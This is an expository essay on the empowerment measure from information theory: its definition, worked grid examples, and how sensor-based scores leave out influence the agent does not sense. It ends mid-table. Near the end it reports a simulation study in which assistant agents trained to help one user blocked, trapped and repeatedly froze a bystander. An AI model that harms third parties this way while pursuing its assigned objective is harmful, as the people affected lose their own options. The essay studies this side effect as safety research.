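# Empowerment and the limits of measuring influence through an agent's own sensors

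## What empowerment measures and why it stops at the sensors

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what its own sensors will later read. The agent can be any animal, robot or computer program that acts on its surroundings and senses them. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and its unit is the bit. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in their 2005 paper *Empowerment* as a universal way to score how good a situation is for the agent in it.

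The three University of Hertfordshire researchers who proposed empowerment started from a biological puzzle. A single wrong move can kill an animal, and because natural selection works largely through death, it gives sparse feedback about which situations to seek. They suggested that organisms might carry a more general guide. Sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account all give the organism more options. Players of the board game Othello had already found that "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, is a good rough guide to the strength of a position. Empowerment extends mobility to any agent with sensors and actuators (the parts it acts with).

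Empowerment counts only the influence that an agent's actions have on its own sensors. The researchers who introduced the measure chose this restriction deliberately. The restriction determines what we can infer about the agent from a high or low score.

### Actions, world states and readings

Empowerment is defined on a model that runs in discrete time steps. At each step the agent takes an action, the action changes the world state, and the sensors turn the new world state into a reading, which the agent may use to choose its next action. The world state is everything except the agent's choice of action, including the agent's body and sensors, the room, the weather and any other agents. The sensor map is the rule that turns a world state into a reading. It may be noisy, and it usually discards a lot of information about the world state. For example, a thermometer gives the same temperature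 however the furniture is arranged.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) expresses this compactly as Y = CX, where X is the world state as a list of numbers, C is the sensor map as a matrix, and Y is the reading. C might, for example, keep an object's position and drop its velocity. If C is the identity matrix, which leaves every number unchanged, the sensor reads the whole state.

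An agent's actions can affect its later sensor readings only through the world, and Klyubin and colleagues treat that route as a communication channel. The agent's choice of actions is the message sent, and the later reading is the message received. The choice made a difference to the reading if someone who sees only the reading can learn something about which actions the agent chose, and not otherwise.

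### The definition, step by step

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a reading S that takes the value s with probability p(s), it is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair four-sided die 2 bits, and a coin with heads on both sides 0. The conditional entropy H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the reading that remains, on average, once one knows the action A. Mutual information is the difference between them:

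I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

It is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading. The relation is symmetric, so it is also the number of bits the reading reveals about the action.

Take an agent with a switch, and a sensor that always reads correctly whether the lamp is on or off. If the agent chooses "on" half the time, the reading carries 1 bit about its choice. If it chooses "on" nine times in ten, the figure falls to about 0.47 bits, because an observer could mostly have guessed. The switch works just as well in the second case; only the agent's habits have changed. To take the habits out, one looks for the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. This is the channel capacity:

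C = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

The lamp's channel capacity is 1 bit. If the sensor misreads one time in ten, whether the lamp is on or off, the capacity drops to about 0.53 bits, and no way of working the switch will raise it. A fraction of a bit sounds odd for a single flick of the switch because the practical meaning of a capacity concerns many repeated uses of the same channel, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*.

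Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to later readings. Let A now stand for a whole sequence of n actions beginning at time t, let Sₜ₊ₙ be the reading n steps later, and let r be the world state at the start. The n-step empowerment in r is then

Eₙ(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; Sₜ₊ₙ | r),

where p(a) ranges over every way of dividing probability among the possible action sequences. The 2005 formula leaves the starting state implicit. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a later survey of the field, write it out, since the same actions can have different effects in different places.

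The number n is the horizon. An effect that reaches the sensors only after n steps adds nothing to the score, however large it is. The standard version uses open-loop control, meaning the agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance and carries it out without reacting to what it senses. Some researchers, including Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, use a closed-loop version in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far.

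### Counting outcomes on a grid

Without noise the formula becomes a simple count. Every action sequence then leads to exactly one reading, so no uncertainty about the reading remains once one knows the actions. H(S|A) is zero, and the mutual information equals H(S). Entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can arrange that by picking its sequences so that each reachable reading comes up equally often. N equally likely readings have an entropy of log₂ N. Hence

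Eₙ = log₂ N,

where N is the number of distinct readings the agent can bring about in n steps. If a hundred different actions all produce the same reading, N is 1 and empowerment is zero.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) work through the simplest case in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. An agent on an endless square grid can move one cell up, down, left or right, and its sensor reports which cell it is in. The four moves lead to four different cells, so the agent's one-step empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

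Over longer horizons, the number of action sequences grows faster than the number of outcomes, because up-then-left and left-then-up end in the same cell. Three moves make 64 sequences but only 16 final cells, so empowerment is 4 bits rather than the 6 that counting sequences would give. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a second paper from 2005 by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, uses a grid with a fifth action, staying put, where the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps.

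| Horizon (steps) | Final cells, four moves | Bits | Final cells, four moves or stay | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.17 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 16 | 4.00 | 25 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 36 | 5.17 | 61 | 5.93 |

On an open grid every cell has the same empowerment, but walls make the scores differ. The same paper maps empowerment over a maze of ten by ten cells. With a horizon of one step, the values run from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can only stay or go back the way it came, to 2.32 bits in a cell with no walls around it. With a horizon of ten steps, the range is 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the high-scoring cells are roughly those with a short average walk to the rest of the maze. The longer horizon makes the score reflect much of the maze's layout rather than only the nearest walls. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes the horizon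 as the foresight of the measure: an object the agent could manipulate has no effect on the score until it comes within the horizon, and then the score jumps.

With noise, counting distinct readings no longer works, because two action sequences can produce overlapping spreads of readings. Researchers then compute the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with equal probabilities for all sequences and repeatedly shifts weight toward those whose results differ most from the average, until the estimate settles. The algorithm converges to the exact capacity but takes a lot of computation, since five actions over ten steps already make almost ten million sequences. Much of the later literature is about approximating the capacity.

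### What the agent could do, and the model this requires

The formula for empowerment does not depend on what the agent does, so an agent may have high empowerment all its life and never use it. Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment the agent's potential to change the world, as distinct from the change it actually makes. In their 2008 study, they describe removing the agent's controller and examining the "empty shell" that remains, the body and everything it could be made to do. The probabilities p(a) in the formula are used to score the agent's situation, not to predict its behaviour.

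Daniel Polani, one of the founders of empowerment research, uses a football example to distinguish the control an agent could have from the control it exercises. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) retells it. A player with the ball can send it to many places, and so has high potential empowerment over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, a player who wants to score has only one sensible choice, and so exercises much less control. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction with a hiker. On the summit, the hiker could take any of many trails, which is potential empowerment. A set of routes that lead down in different directions has effective empowerment, the mutual information that a particular way of behaving achieves. Many current machine-learning methods that teach agents a varied set of skills maximize effective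 empowerment, and papers do not always say which kind they mean. Here "empowerment" always means potential empowerment, which is defined as a maximum.

Computing empowerment requires a model of how actions affect sensor readings. The model gives the probability p(s|a, r) of each reading s that may follow an action sequence a from world state r. Salge and colleagues stress that this is less than a full model of the world. An agent on the grid needs to know where each move will take it, but need not know about anything that doesn't affect its position sensor. It can also learn the model from experience. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, had simulated agents estimate the probabilities as they acted, using a statistical technique that fits a smooth function to the transitions observed so far.

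Errors in the agent's model distort its estimated empowerment. If the grid agent doesn't know which cell it occupies, any move might lead to any position reading, so its estimate falls from 2 bits to zero even though it can move as well as before. Salge and colleagues mention a subtler case. A region the agent has barely explored looks noisy in its model, which lowers the estimated empowerment there, so the agent avoids a place where it might have had plenty of control.

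### The founders' case for ending the channel at the sensors

Counting the different results of an agent's actions requires deciding what makes two results different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a reader who can turn a page of a book with either hand. The two actions have the same result if all that matters is which page lies open afterwards, but different results if what the reader sees and feels during the turn also counts, because a different hand moves. Neither answer is wrong, and nothing about the book or the hands determines which to use.

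(The standard formula in fact needs some help here, because it takes a single reading at the end, when both hands may be back in the reader's lap. The founders allow for this. One may replace the last reading with the whole run of readings, or with the agent's memory.)

Their second example concerns control that the agent does not know it has. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron in the patient's own brain fire. If the patient never perceives any consequence of the firing, directly or indirectly, the patient will never find out. Klyubin and colleagues exclude this control from their measure of what the patient can do, because they define what an agent does entirely by what the agent perceives. Other agents' perceptions and the influence visible from a "god's eye view" of the world do not affect the score.

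Klyubin and colleagues draw for this on the psychologist James Gibson, whose ecological approach to perception they cite in both 2005 papers. Gibson held that animals and people ordinarily experience places by what those places let them perceive and do, rather than as geometrical space filled with Newtonian objects. If that is right, a measure of an animal's options should use the distinctions the animal itself makes. Klyubin and colleagues go further and treat "the environment" itself as a by-product of how an agent's sensors and actuators work together.

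They also had a practical motive, which was that an agent can only be guided by a quantity it can work out "on-board", from its own data. Salge and colleagues later made this an explicit requirement for any general-purpose drive, saying that an agent should always have all the information it needs to determine its next action. This rules out scores that depend on facts the agent cannot access, such as the patient's hidden neuron. An animal cannot steer toward situations in which it controls things it will never notice, so an urge to try would have little evolutionary benefit.

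"Different result" has no meaning until someone picks the variables to compare, and the agent's own sensors are a principled choice that needs no tuning for each agent. The computability argument is sound for an agent choosing its own actions, though it describes an ideal more than common practice. In their experiments with a simulated block world, Salge and colleagues assume that the agent already has an exact causal model and knows the world's exact state. Klyubin and colleagues mention that an outside experimenter can do the calculation just as well, in which case the agent doesn't need to know anything about empowerment. An outside experimenter can look beyond the agent's sensors, so the main reason for stopping there no longer applies.

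In the neurosurgeon example, the patient can make the neuron fire. Klyubin and colleagues accept this but don't count it as empowerment, because they consider it of no use to the patient. The formula would give the same value even if the neuron's firing mattered to somebody else.

Empowerment is a joint measure of acting and sensing. Salge and colleagues compare it with two notions from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines. Controllability is how far inputs can move a system, and observability is how much of the system's condition can be recovered from its outputs. Empowerment needs both, so a low value can come from weak actuators or poor sensors, and it is impossible to tell which from the value alone.

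### Two quantities under one name

Many papers nevertheless define empowerment as the capacity from actions to the future state of the world, with no sensor in the formula. Salge and colleagues trace this to some early work that equated the sensor reading S with the world state R, on the assumption that the agent could see everything. Empowerment then measured influence on the world as a whole. The two definitions are easy to confuse in the bare grid and the maze, where only the agent's position can change. A position sensor there reads the full state, so both definitions give the same number.

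The 2005 paper explicitly ends the channel at the sensor, but some later papers describe the original definition differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both credit the founders with a definition that ends at the future state. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) does the same, and credits Philippe Capdepuy with the move to observations in 2011. Jung and colleagues use both definitions in one paper. In the abstract, they explain that empowerment covers only influence the agent's sensors can register, but their formula a few pages later runs from the action to the successor state.

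Other recent papers define empowerment in terms of what the agent senses. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, describe it as an agent's capacity to influence its future observations. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the sensor reading as its default endpoint and calls the result "observation empowerment", which makes clear which quantity is meant.

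In a simulation where the agent observes everything, the choice of endpoint changes nothing, and that probably explains why the ambiguity has lasted. It matters as soon as the sensor map discards something the agent can affect. The two quantities therefore need separate names:

- **Sensor-based empowerment** is the capacity from actions to the agent's sensor readings, as in the original definition.
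- **World-state empowerment** is the same capacity with the world state in place of the reading.

An agent's influence over its sensor readings, measured in information, can never exceed its influence over the state of the world, since a reading carries no more information about the actions than the state that produced it. Csaky (2026) derives bounds on the gap between the two in *Prediction and Empowerment*.

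### True dynamics and believed dynamics

A separate distinction, easily confused with this one, is whether p(s|a) in the formula holds the environment's true probabilities or the agent's beliefs about them. Wilson and colleagues call the first case objective empowerment, which is the control an agent could have in principle, and the second subjective empowerment, which is the control it believes it has. The two values get closer as the agent's beliefs become more accurate.

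The channel ends at the agent's observations for both objective and subjective empowerment, so even the objective version is not measured on the world itself. If a patient had perfectly accurate beliefs about every sensation, the two values would be equal, and neither would include the neuron that only the neurosurgeon can see.

Wilson and colleagues illustrate empowerment with a T-maze that has cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue that reveals which arm has the cheese. Until it knows the layout, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one option. Counting the cue as the other, the agent has two distinguishable options, or 1 bit of empowerment. If it enters an arm, it is trapped there and sees the same thing whatever it does, so its empowerment falls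 to 0. If it visits the cue first, all three actions have different and predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits.

The experimenters set the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions to the true probabilities, so subjective and objective empowerment were equal throughout. Yet visiting the cue raised the score by more than half a bit without moving the cheese, because the agent learned which of two possible worlds it was in. An observer who knew the layout from the start would have computed 1.585 bits before the first move.

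That gap corresponds to an older use of the same two words. In Klyubin and colleagues' 2008 study, "objective" empowerment assumes full knowledge of the starting state, while "subjective" empowerment uses only what the agent can infer from its past sensor readings. The 2008 distinction is therefore about knowledge of the starting state, whereas the 2026 one is about knowledge of what the agent's actions do. From here on, "objective" and "subjective" have their 2026 meanings.

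### Something to maximize, or something to cap

Most researchers have treated empowerment as a quantity to maximize. An agent with no assigned task can move toward states where its empowerment is high, following the founders' principle that, other things being equal, one should keep one's options open. Salge and colleagues hypothesize that this drive should produce behaviour that helps with a wide range of goals the agent may receive later. They acknowledge that an empowerment maximizer will not seek out a goal state that offers few options.

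For years, computing empowerment was practical only in small worlds. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximize it in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight off enemies. The agents maximized empowerment over the contents of their inventory and got no reward for any particular achievement. Early in training, they learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. An assistant can also maximize the empowerment of someone else, such as the person it serves. An agent can raise its own empowerment by going where its actions have clearer effects or by modifying its sensors and actuators, as Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005.

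The opposite use, motivated by AI safety, is an empowerment cap, a limit or penalty on an agent's empowerment meant to keep its influence small. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that agents that are good at pursuing goals tend to acquire power whatever the goal is. Recognizing that an AI system is amassing power requires some way to measure that power. A penalty on empowerment is meant to discourage the system from getting into positions where it could do a great deal, whether or not it intends to.

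Empowerment was designed to help an agent decide what to do next, and the agent has no use for effects it cannot perceive. But an overseer who caps an agent's empowerment needs to know what the agent can do to other people and their property, and much of that may never show up in the agent's own sensor readings.

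## How influence the agent does not sense goes uncounted

Some of an agent's effects on the world do not change its sensor readings within the horizon. These effects are its unsensed influence, which sensor-based empowerment leaves out. A short derivation gives the size of this influence in bits.

### Why a reading cannot carry more than the world state

Fix the world state in which the agent starts. Let A be its sequence of n actions, R the world state n steps later, and S the reading that the sensors take from R. The actions can change the reading only by changing the world, so the three variables form a chain:

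A → R → S.

An observer who already knows R learns nothing more about the actions from the sensor reading S, because any variation left in S comes from noise that does not depend on the actions.

One can add up the information that R and S together carry about A in either order, starting with the world state or with the reading:

I(A; R) + I(A; S | R) = I(A; S) + I(A; R | S).

Here I(A; S | R) is the information that S adds about A for someone who already knows R. The chain makes that term zero, which leaves

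I(A; R) = I(A; S) + I(A; R | S).

The last term is the agent's unsensed influence for a given way of acting, which is the information about the actions that is present in the world but missing from the reading. This term cannot be negative, so I(A; S) ≤ I(A; R). This is the data-processing inequality of information theory, which states that nothing that happens to a signal after it leaves its source can add information about the source.

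The inequality holds for every way of dividing probability among the action sequences. Take the division that maximizes I(A; S), which gives the sensor-based empowerment. The same division yields at least as much information about the world state, and world-state empowerment is the maximum over all divisions, so it is at least as large again. Therefore

sensor-based empowerment ≤ world-state empowerment.

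The derivation relies on the sensors being part of the world state. If the agent turns its camera to the wall, R describes the camera's direction too, so the chain still holds.

Without noise, both quantities can be found by counting. If the agent can bring about M world states, and these produce N different readings, the gap between the two quantities is log₂ M − log₂ N. The gap is zero exactly when no two reachable states give the same reading. Failing to distinguish states that the agent cannot reach within the horizon does not lower the score. Randomness in the world relaxes the condition further. If the weather changes by chance, a sensor that cannot detect it does not lower the score, because the weather carries no information about the agent's actions.

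Csaky proves that the gap also has an upper bound, which is the most uncertainty about the world state that can remain after seeing the sensor reading, however the agent chooses its actions. For example, if each reading could come from at most two states, the gap is at most one bit.

### A robot with a flood valve

At each step, a robot on an open grid moves one cell up, down, left or right and sets a flood valve to open or shut. It can combine any move with either setting, so in one step it can bring about 4 × 2 = 8 different world states. Its world-state empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

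Suppose the agent's only sensor reports its position. The eight outcomes now produce four readings, so the sensor-based empowerment is 2 bits instead of 3. It leaves out the agent's influence over the valve because the sensor does not detect the valve's state.

Adding a gauge that shows whether the valve is open, but is wrong 10% of the time, raises the robot's empowerment by about 0.53 bits, the same as a lamp sensor with that error rate. This adds to the empowerment from movement because the robot can choose its move and its valve setting independently.

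| What the sensors report | Sensor-based empowerment (bits) | World-state empowerment (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Position, and a gauge that is wrong 10% of the time | 2.53 | 3.00 | 0.47 |
| Position, and a perfect gauge | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

The gap can grow with the horizon. Suppose the valve feeds a canal, and each step's water, or the lack of it, travels downstream as a separate stretch. After ten steps the robot can be in any of 121 cells, which is 6.92 bits. The canal holds a record of ten independent valve settings, which adds 10 bits. World-state empowerment is then 16.92 bits, and a position sensor registers about 41% of it.

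None of these figures depends on what the water does. The missing bit is the same size whether the valve floods a bucket or a valley, because bits measure the number of distinguishable alternatives, and both cases have two. World-state empowerment includes the valve, but it also assigns one bit in both cases. The values differ only if the flood changes how many different outcomes the robot can bring about later, for instance by cutting off part of the grid.

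The gap distorts comparisons when its size varies between situations. A constant gap would do little harm, since every situation would lose the same amount. A second site, for example, might have the same open grid but no valve. With position sensing only, the robot scores 2 bits at both sites, but its world-state empowerment is 3 bits at the site with the valve and 2 at the site without it. Someone who used the sensor-based score to pick the site where the robot could do less would have no reason to prefer either. Csaky gives a general rule for two objectives scaled from 0 to 1. If one picks the best option by the first objective, the loss on the second is at most the amount by which the difference between the two objectives varies across the options. A small gap at the chosen option therefore does not guarantee a small loss, because the gap at the rejected options also matters.

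### Four ways for influence to drop out

The simplest case is the robot with only a position sensor, which cannot sense its other effects on the world. The person calculating empowerment can also leave out effects that the agent does sense. In their simulated block world, Salge and colleagues let the agent see everything and rearrange the blocks around it, but they count only the positions it could end up in. A block therefore affects the score only if it opens or closes a route. They note that such a restriction can be useful because it directs empowerment at one aspect of the world.

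Klyubin and colleagues, who introduced empowerment, computed it in 2008 for a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to its top. The agent pushes the cart left or right ten times in a row, and then its sensor measures the angle of the pole. If the pole starts beyond a critical tilt, it falls whatever the agent does, and empowerment drops abruptly to zero. The pushes still determine where the cart ends up on the track, but the sensor measures only the pole's angle, so the agent gets the same score as one that cannot move the cart.

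Influence also goes uncounted when different outcomes produce the same sensor reading. The angle sensor in that experiment sorts all possible angles into 101 equal bins. The ten pushes make 1,024 possible sequences, which could in principle carry 10 bits, but 101 bins can never carry more than 6.66. The same study also used an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds and measured the distance to what was in front of it. The empowerment calculated from a single recording ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits, depending on how finely the tilts and distances were divided. Part of that range comes from how the actions (the tilts) were divided, rather than the readings (the distances).

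Sensor noise hides influence gradually. A valve gauge that is wrong 10% of the time adds 0.53 bits, one that is wrong 25% of the time adds 0.19, and one that is wrong half the time adds nothing. A gauge that is always wrong adds a full bit, because an observer can reverse its readings. They must differ reliably, but they need not be accurate. Only noise in the sensors widens the gap between the two kinds of empowerment. If the valve itself jams at random, both fall, because the robot has less control over the water.

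Lastly, influence can go uncounted because its effects reach the sensors too late. If the robot's only water sensor is far downstream and the water takes six steps to reach it, empowerment measured over a five-step horizon doesn't count the valve's effect at all. World-state empowerment counts it from the first step, because an open valve and a filling canal are already differences in the world. The standard formula also misses brief effects that are over by the end of the horizon, because it uses only the sensor reading taken then. Klyubin and colleagues use the example of a predator chasing its prey to show how much the result can depend on the horizon. The chase uses time and energy, which lowers the predator's empowerment over a short horizon, but a successful hunt raises it over a long one because the predator lives longer and can do more.

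### An agent with a wrong model

An agent may also undercount its influence because its model of the world is wrong, even if its sensors are perfect. Suppose the valve robot has a perfect gauge, but in its model the valve handle does nothing. The robot will then calculate its empowerment as 2 bits. The true channel from its actions to its readings carries 3 bits, because the gauge does move when the handle does. In the terms of Wilson and colleagues, the error lowers the robot's subjective empowerment but not its objective empowerment.

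This error can go in either direction. If the handle has come loose from the valve and the robot doesn't know it, the robot will compute 3 bits when it has only 2. Its estimate exceeds even its world-state empowerment, which is possible because the data-processing inequality limits only the true sensor-based value, not a mistaken agent's estimate of it.

Not knowing the starting state, as in the T-maze, is a milder problem. Salge and colleagues note in their 2013 survey that knowing it can never lower the average score. In the robot dog experiment, for example, a book stood in front of the dog part of the time, which changed what its distance sensor would read at each tilt. When Klyubin and colleagues took into account whether the book was there, the range of scores rose from 0.52–2.03 bits to 0.61–2.15 bits.

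The score alone does not show whether a robot lacks a sensor or has a wrong model. Wilson and colleagues interpret a value between zero and the maximum as a sign that unresolved ambiguity about the environment is limiting the agent's control. But the robot with only a position sensor also gets an intermediate value, 2 bits out of a possible 3, even though it may know everything about its environment. Practice can distinguish the two cases, because a robot with a gauge and a wrong model can correct the model by working the handle and watching the gauge, while a robot with no gauge will get the same score however long it practises. When Salge and colleagues wrote in 2014, little research had explored how empowerment behaves while an agent is still learning.

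### The box the agent could push but not perceive

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, one of their first two papers on empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues gave an example of influence the agent does not sense. They placed a box on their endless grid and computed the agent's five-step empowerment from every cell around it. The agent had the same five actions as before, and its sensor always gave its own position.

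The runs differed in whether the agent could push the box and, separately, in whether its sensor included the box's position. When the box could not move, an agent that walked into it stayed where it was. When the agent could push the box, it moved one cell ahead.

| | Box the agent cannot move | Box the agent can push |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does not perceive the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits in every cell |
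| Agent perceives the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

Only the agent and the box can change in this world, so the bottom row is also the world-state empowerment. The difference between the rows is the influence that goes uncounted when the sensor omits the box.

When the box is immovable, sensing it makes no difference, because its position never changes and so carries no information about the agent's actions. The box still affects the score of an agent that cannot perceive it, because it blocks some paths. An agent close to the box can reach slightly fewer than 61 cells, and this is reflected in the agent's own position. An effect that the agent has no sensor for may therefore still be counted if it indirectly changes what another sensor detects.

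The pushable box never gets in the agent's way, so the agent's position after five steps is the same with or without it. If the sensor omits the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as on an empty grid. If the sensor includes the box, empowerment rises to 7.79 bits in the best cell, or about 221 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions, compared with 61 positions for the agent alone. Sensing only the agent's position therefore leaves up to 1.86 bits of influence uncounted.

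When an agent senses only its own position, an immovable box lowers its empowerment nearby, while a box it can push has no effect on its empowerment. An agent guided by this position-only measure would therefore tend to keep away from the box it cannot move and would have no reason to avoid or approach the one it can. These values are calculated from the definition for a noiseless world with one object, so they don't show how often unsensed influence of this size occurs elsewhere.

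Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, use the same experiment to explain the two kinds of information that empowerment excludes. One is sensory information the agent cannot affect, such as the position of a box it sees but cannot move. The other is "unperceivable actions", which they identify with H(A|S), the uncertainty about the actions that remains once the sensor reading is known.

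H(A|S) overestimates unsensed influence. On an empty grid, moving up then left leaves the world in the same final state as moving left then up, so no sensor could tell the two apart afterwards. H(A|S) includes this uncertainty about which sequence the agent took, as well as the uncertainty that comes from not sensing the box. The term from the derivation above, I(A; R | S), includes only uncertainty between actions that left the world in different states.

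### Whether an agent can use control it never perceives

Klyubin and colleagues would not regard the missing 1.86 bits as a defect. They would reply, as they do about the patient's neuron, that control an agent never perceives is of no use to it. Salge and colleagues add that control is reproducible only if the agent senses it. They even treat a score of zero as equivalent to the agent's death, as far as empowerment is concerned.

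Klyubin and colleagues also make an evolutionary argument. Processing information takes energy, so they expect that actions an organism cannot tell apart through its sensors will tend to degenerate over generations. If so, living things should end up with little control that they cannot sense.

The reply is sound for the purpose the founders had in mind. Suppose the valve robot has no gauge and the water never affects its position sensor. Opening the valve then produces the same readings as shutting it. No method that learns only from those readings could come to prefer one setting to the other, and if the robot did something useful by luck, it could not know to do it again. An agent that has no assigned task and chooses where to go only from its own experience therefore loses nothing by ignoring the valve.

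Even so, "cannot use" is too strong as a general claim. People post letters without seeing them arrive, because they know from other sources what the post office does and care about more than their own later sensations. A robot without a gauge could likewise keep a village dry if its builders had told it which way to turn the handle and given it the goal of preventing floods. An agent needs to sense an effect to discover it or check on it, but it can bring the effect about on purpose if it has a correct model and a reason to do so.

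The evolutionary argument has a gap too. Many unsensed effects are by-products of actions whose other results the animal does sense. A bee carries pollen from flower to flower while it collects nectar, and the fruit appears weeks later. The bee would keep its wings and legs even though it never perceives the fruit, because it needs them for other things. Machines face no comparable evolutionary pressure. Engineers fit the sensors that the task requires and the budget allows. A delivery robot must be able to locate itself, but its task doesn't require it to detect a traffic jam it causes.

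The reply fails as a way to judge an agent's effect on others. The people in the valley get equally wet whether or not the robot has a gauge, and a town still loses its electricity if the agent that flips the switch never observes the result. Control that an agent cannot benefit from can still affect others. Klyubin and colleagues never claimed otherwise, since they designed the measure for the agent's own use.

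### When the channel belongs to someone else

With better sensors, the robot's measured empowerment would include its control of the valve. But when an AI system maximizes the empowerment of a person it serves, it leaves out the influence of other people who share the same space, and better sensors would not fix that omission.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how often such an assistant reduces a bystander's influence. They simulated five-by-five grids with walls and boxes, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander were simple programs that headed for a goal, received a reward when they reached it, and then got a new goal elsewhere. Boxes could block their way, and the assistant could move the boxes. The researchers trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour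 to collect more reward.

Yang and colleagues trained assistants either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's current goal and help with it. They gave the assistants four levels of ability, with 100 randomly generated layouts for each. After training, they counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

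| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered, assistant raises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. Some that could only push boxes stayed on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Others arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it would have done nothing for the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when it tried to move near the user.

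Among assistants that raised the user's empowerment, those that could move any box disempowered the bystander less often than those that had to stand next to a box to push or pull it. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the freer assistants had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way. They explain the 96% figure with another hypothesis, that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and freezing the bystander removes that noise. The empowerment-based assistant's calculation of the user's options already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so this assistant would have less to gain from freezing.

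Weak sensors cannot account for these results, because Yang and colleagues measure influence on the state of the world three steps later, with no sensor map in the formula. (They use effective rather than potential empowerment.) The bystander loses out because the assistant's objective includes only the channel from the user's actions to the future state. The researchers computed the bystander's channel separately, and only after training. An assistant with a perfect view of the grid would have the same objective and be just as indifferent to the bystander. The state even includes the bystander's position, so any ability of the user to determine where the bystander ends up counts toward the user's empowerment.

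The study counts any drop in the bystander's empowerment as disempowerment, so the percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence, not how much they lost. The comparison is with an assistant that moves boxes at random rather than with no assistant. The worlds are also tiny, and the simulated bystanders never adapt to being blocked. The results show that the side effect can arise without a hostile objective and that its frequency depends heavily on what the assistant is trying to do, but they can't be used to estimate how common it would be among real people.

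In a further test, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 106 layouts in which an assistant trained to help only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and did not significantly change it in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward. The assistant also had to know what actions the bystander could take, which becomes harder with each additional person.

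## How widening, narrowing or replacing sensors changes the number

An agent's empowerment can rise in two ways, through a move to a better place or through changes to its sensors and actuators. In the experiments of their first paper on the measure, Klyubin and colleagues explored only the second. Changing a sensor can greatly raise or lower the score without changing the agent's power over anything else.

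In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues set out where the sensor enters the calculation. For a single step,

p(s|a, r) = Σ p(r′|a, r) p(s|r′),

where the sum runs over the world states r′ that may follow. The term p(r′|a, r) is the probability that action a leads from r to r′, and p(s|r′) is the sensor map. A stronger motor changes p(r′|a, r), while a cover on the lens changes p(s|r′). Moving somewhere else changes only the starting state r.

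Because the world state includes the sensors, one can describe a robot that has turned its camera either as having a changed sensor or as being in a new starting state. The score is the same under both descriptions, so there is no sharp line between finding a better place and altering a sensor.

### Sensors bred for a high score

Klyubin and colleagues had a computer search for the sensors that would give an agent the most empowerment. The agent lives on an endless grid and can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. A source at the centre emits a signal that weakens with the square of the distance. The sensor is a set of sampling points at fixed positions around the agent, and its reading is which point receives the strongest signal, with ties broken at random. A sensor with 20 points has 20 possible readings.

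The search began with five random layouts. In each generation, every layout produced five offspring with points added or removed, and the best five of the parents and offspring survived. The researchers made at least ten runs of 1,000 generations each. A layout's fitness was the agent's four-step empowerment minus a small penalty for each point, which Klyubin and colleagues (2008) give as 0.001. Layouts could have at most 20 points, all within a 21-by-21 square centred on the agent.

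| Agent's starting cell | Empowerment with the best sensor (bits) | Equivalent number of equally likely readings | World-state empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), at the source | 4.322 | 20.0 | 5.36 |
| (10, 0) | 4.322 | 20.0 | 5.36 |
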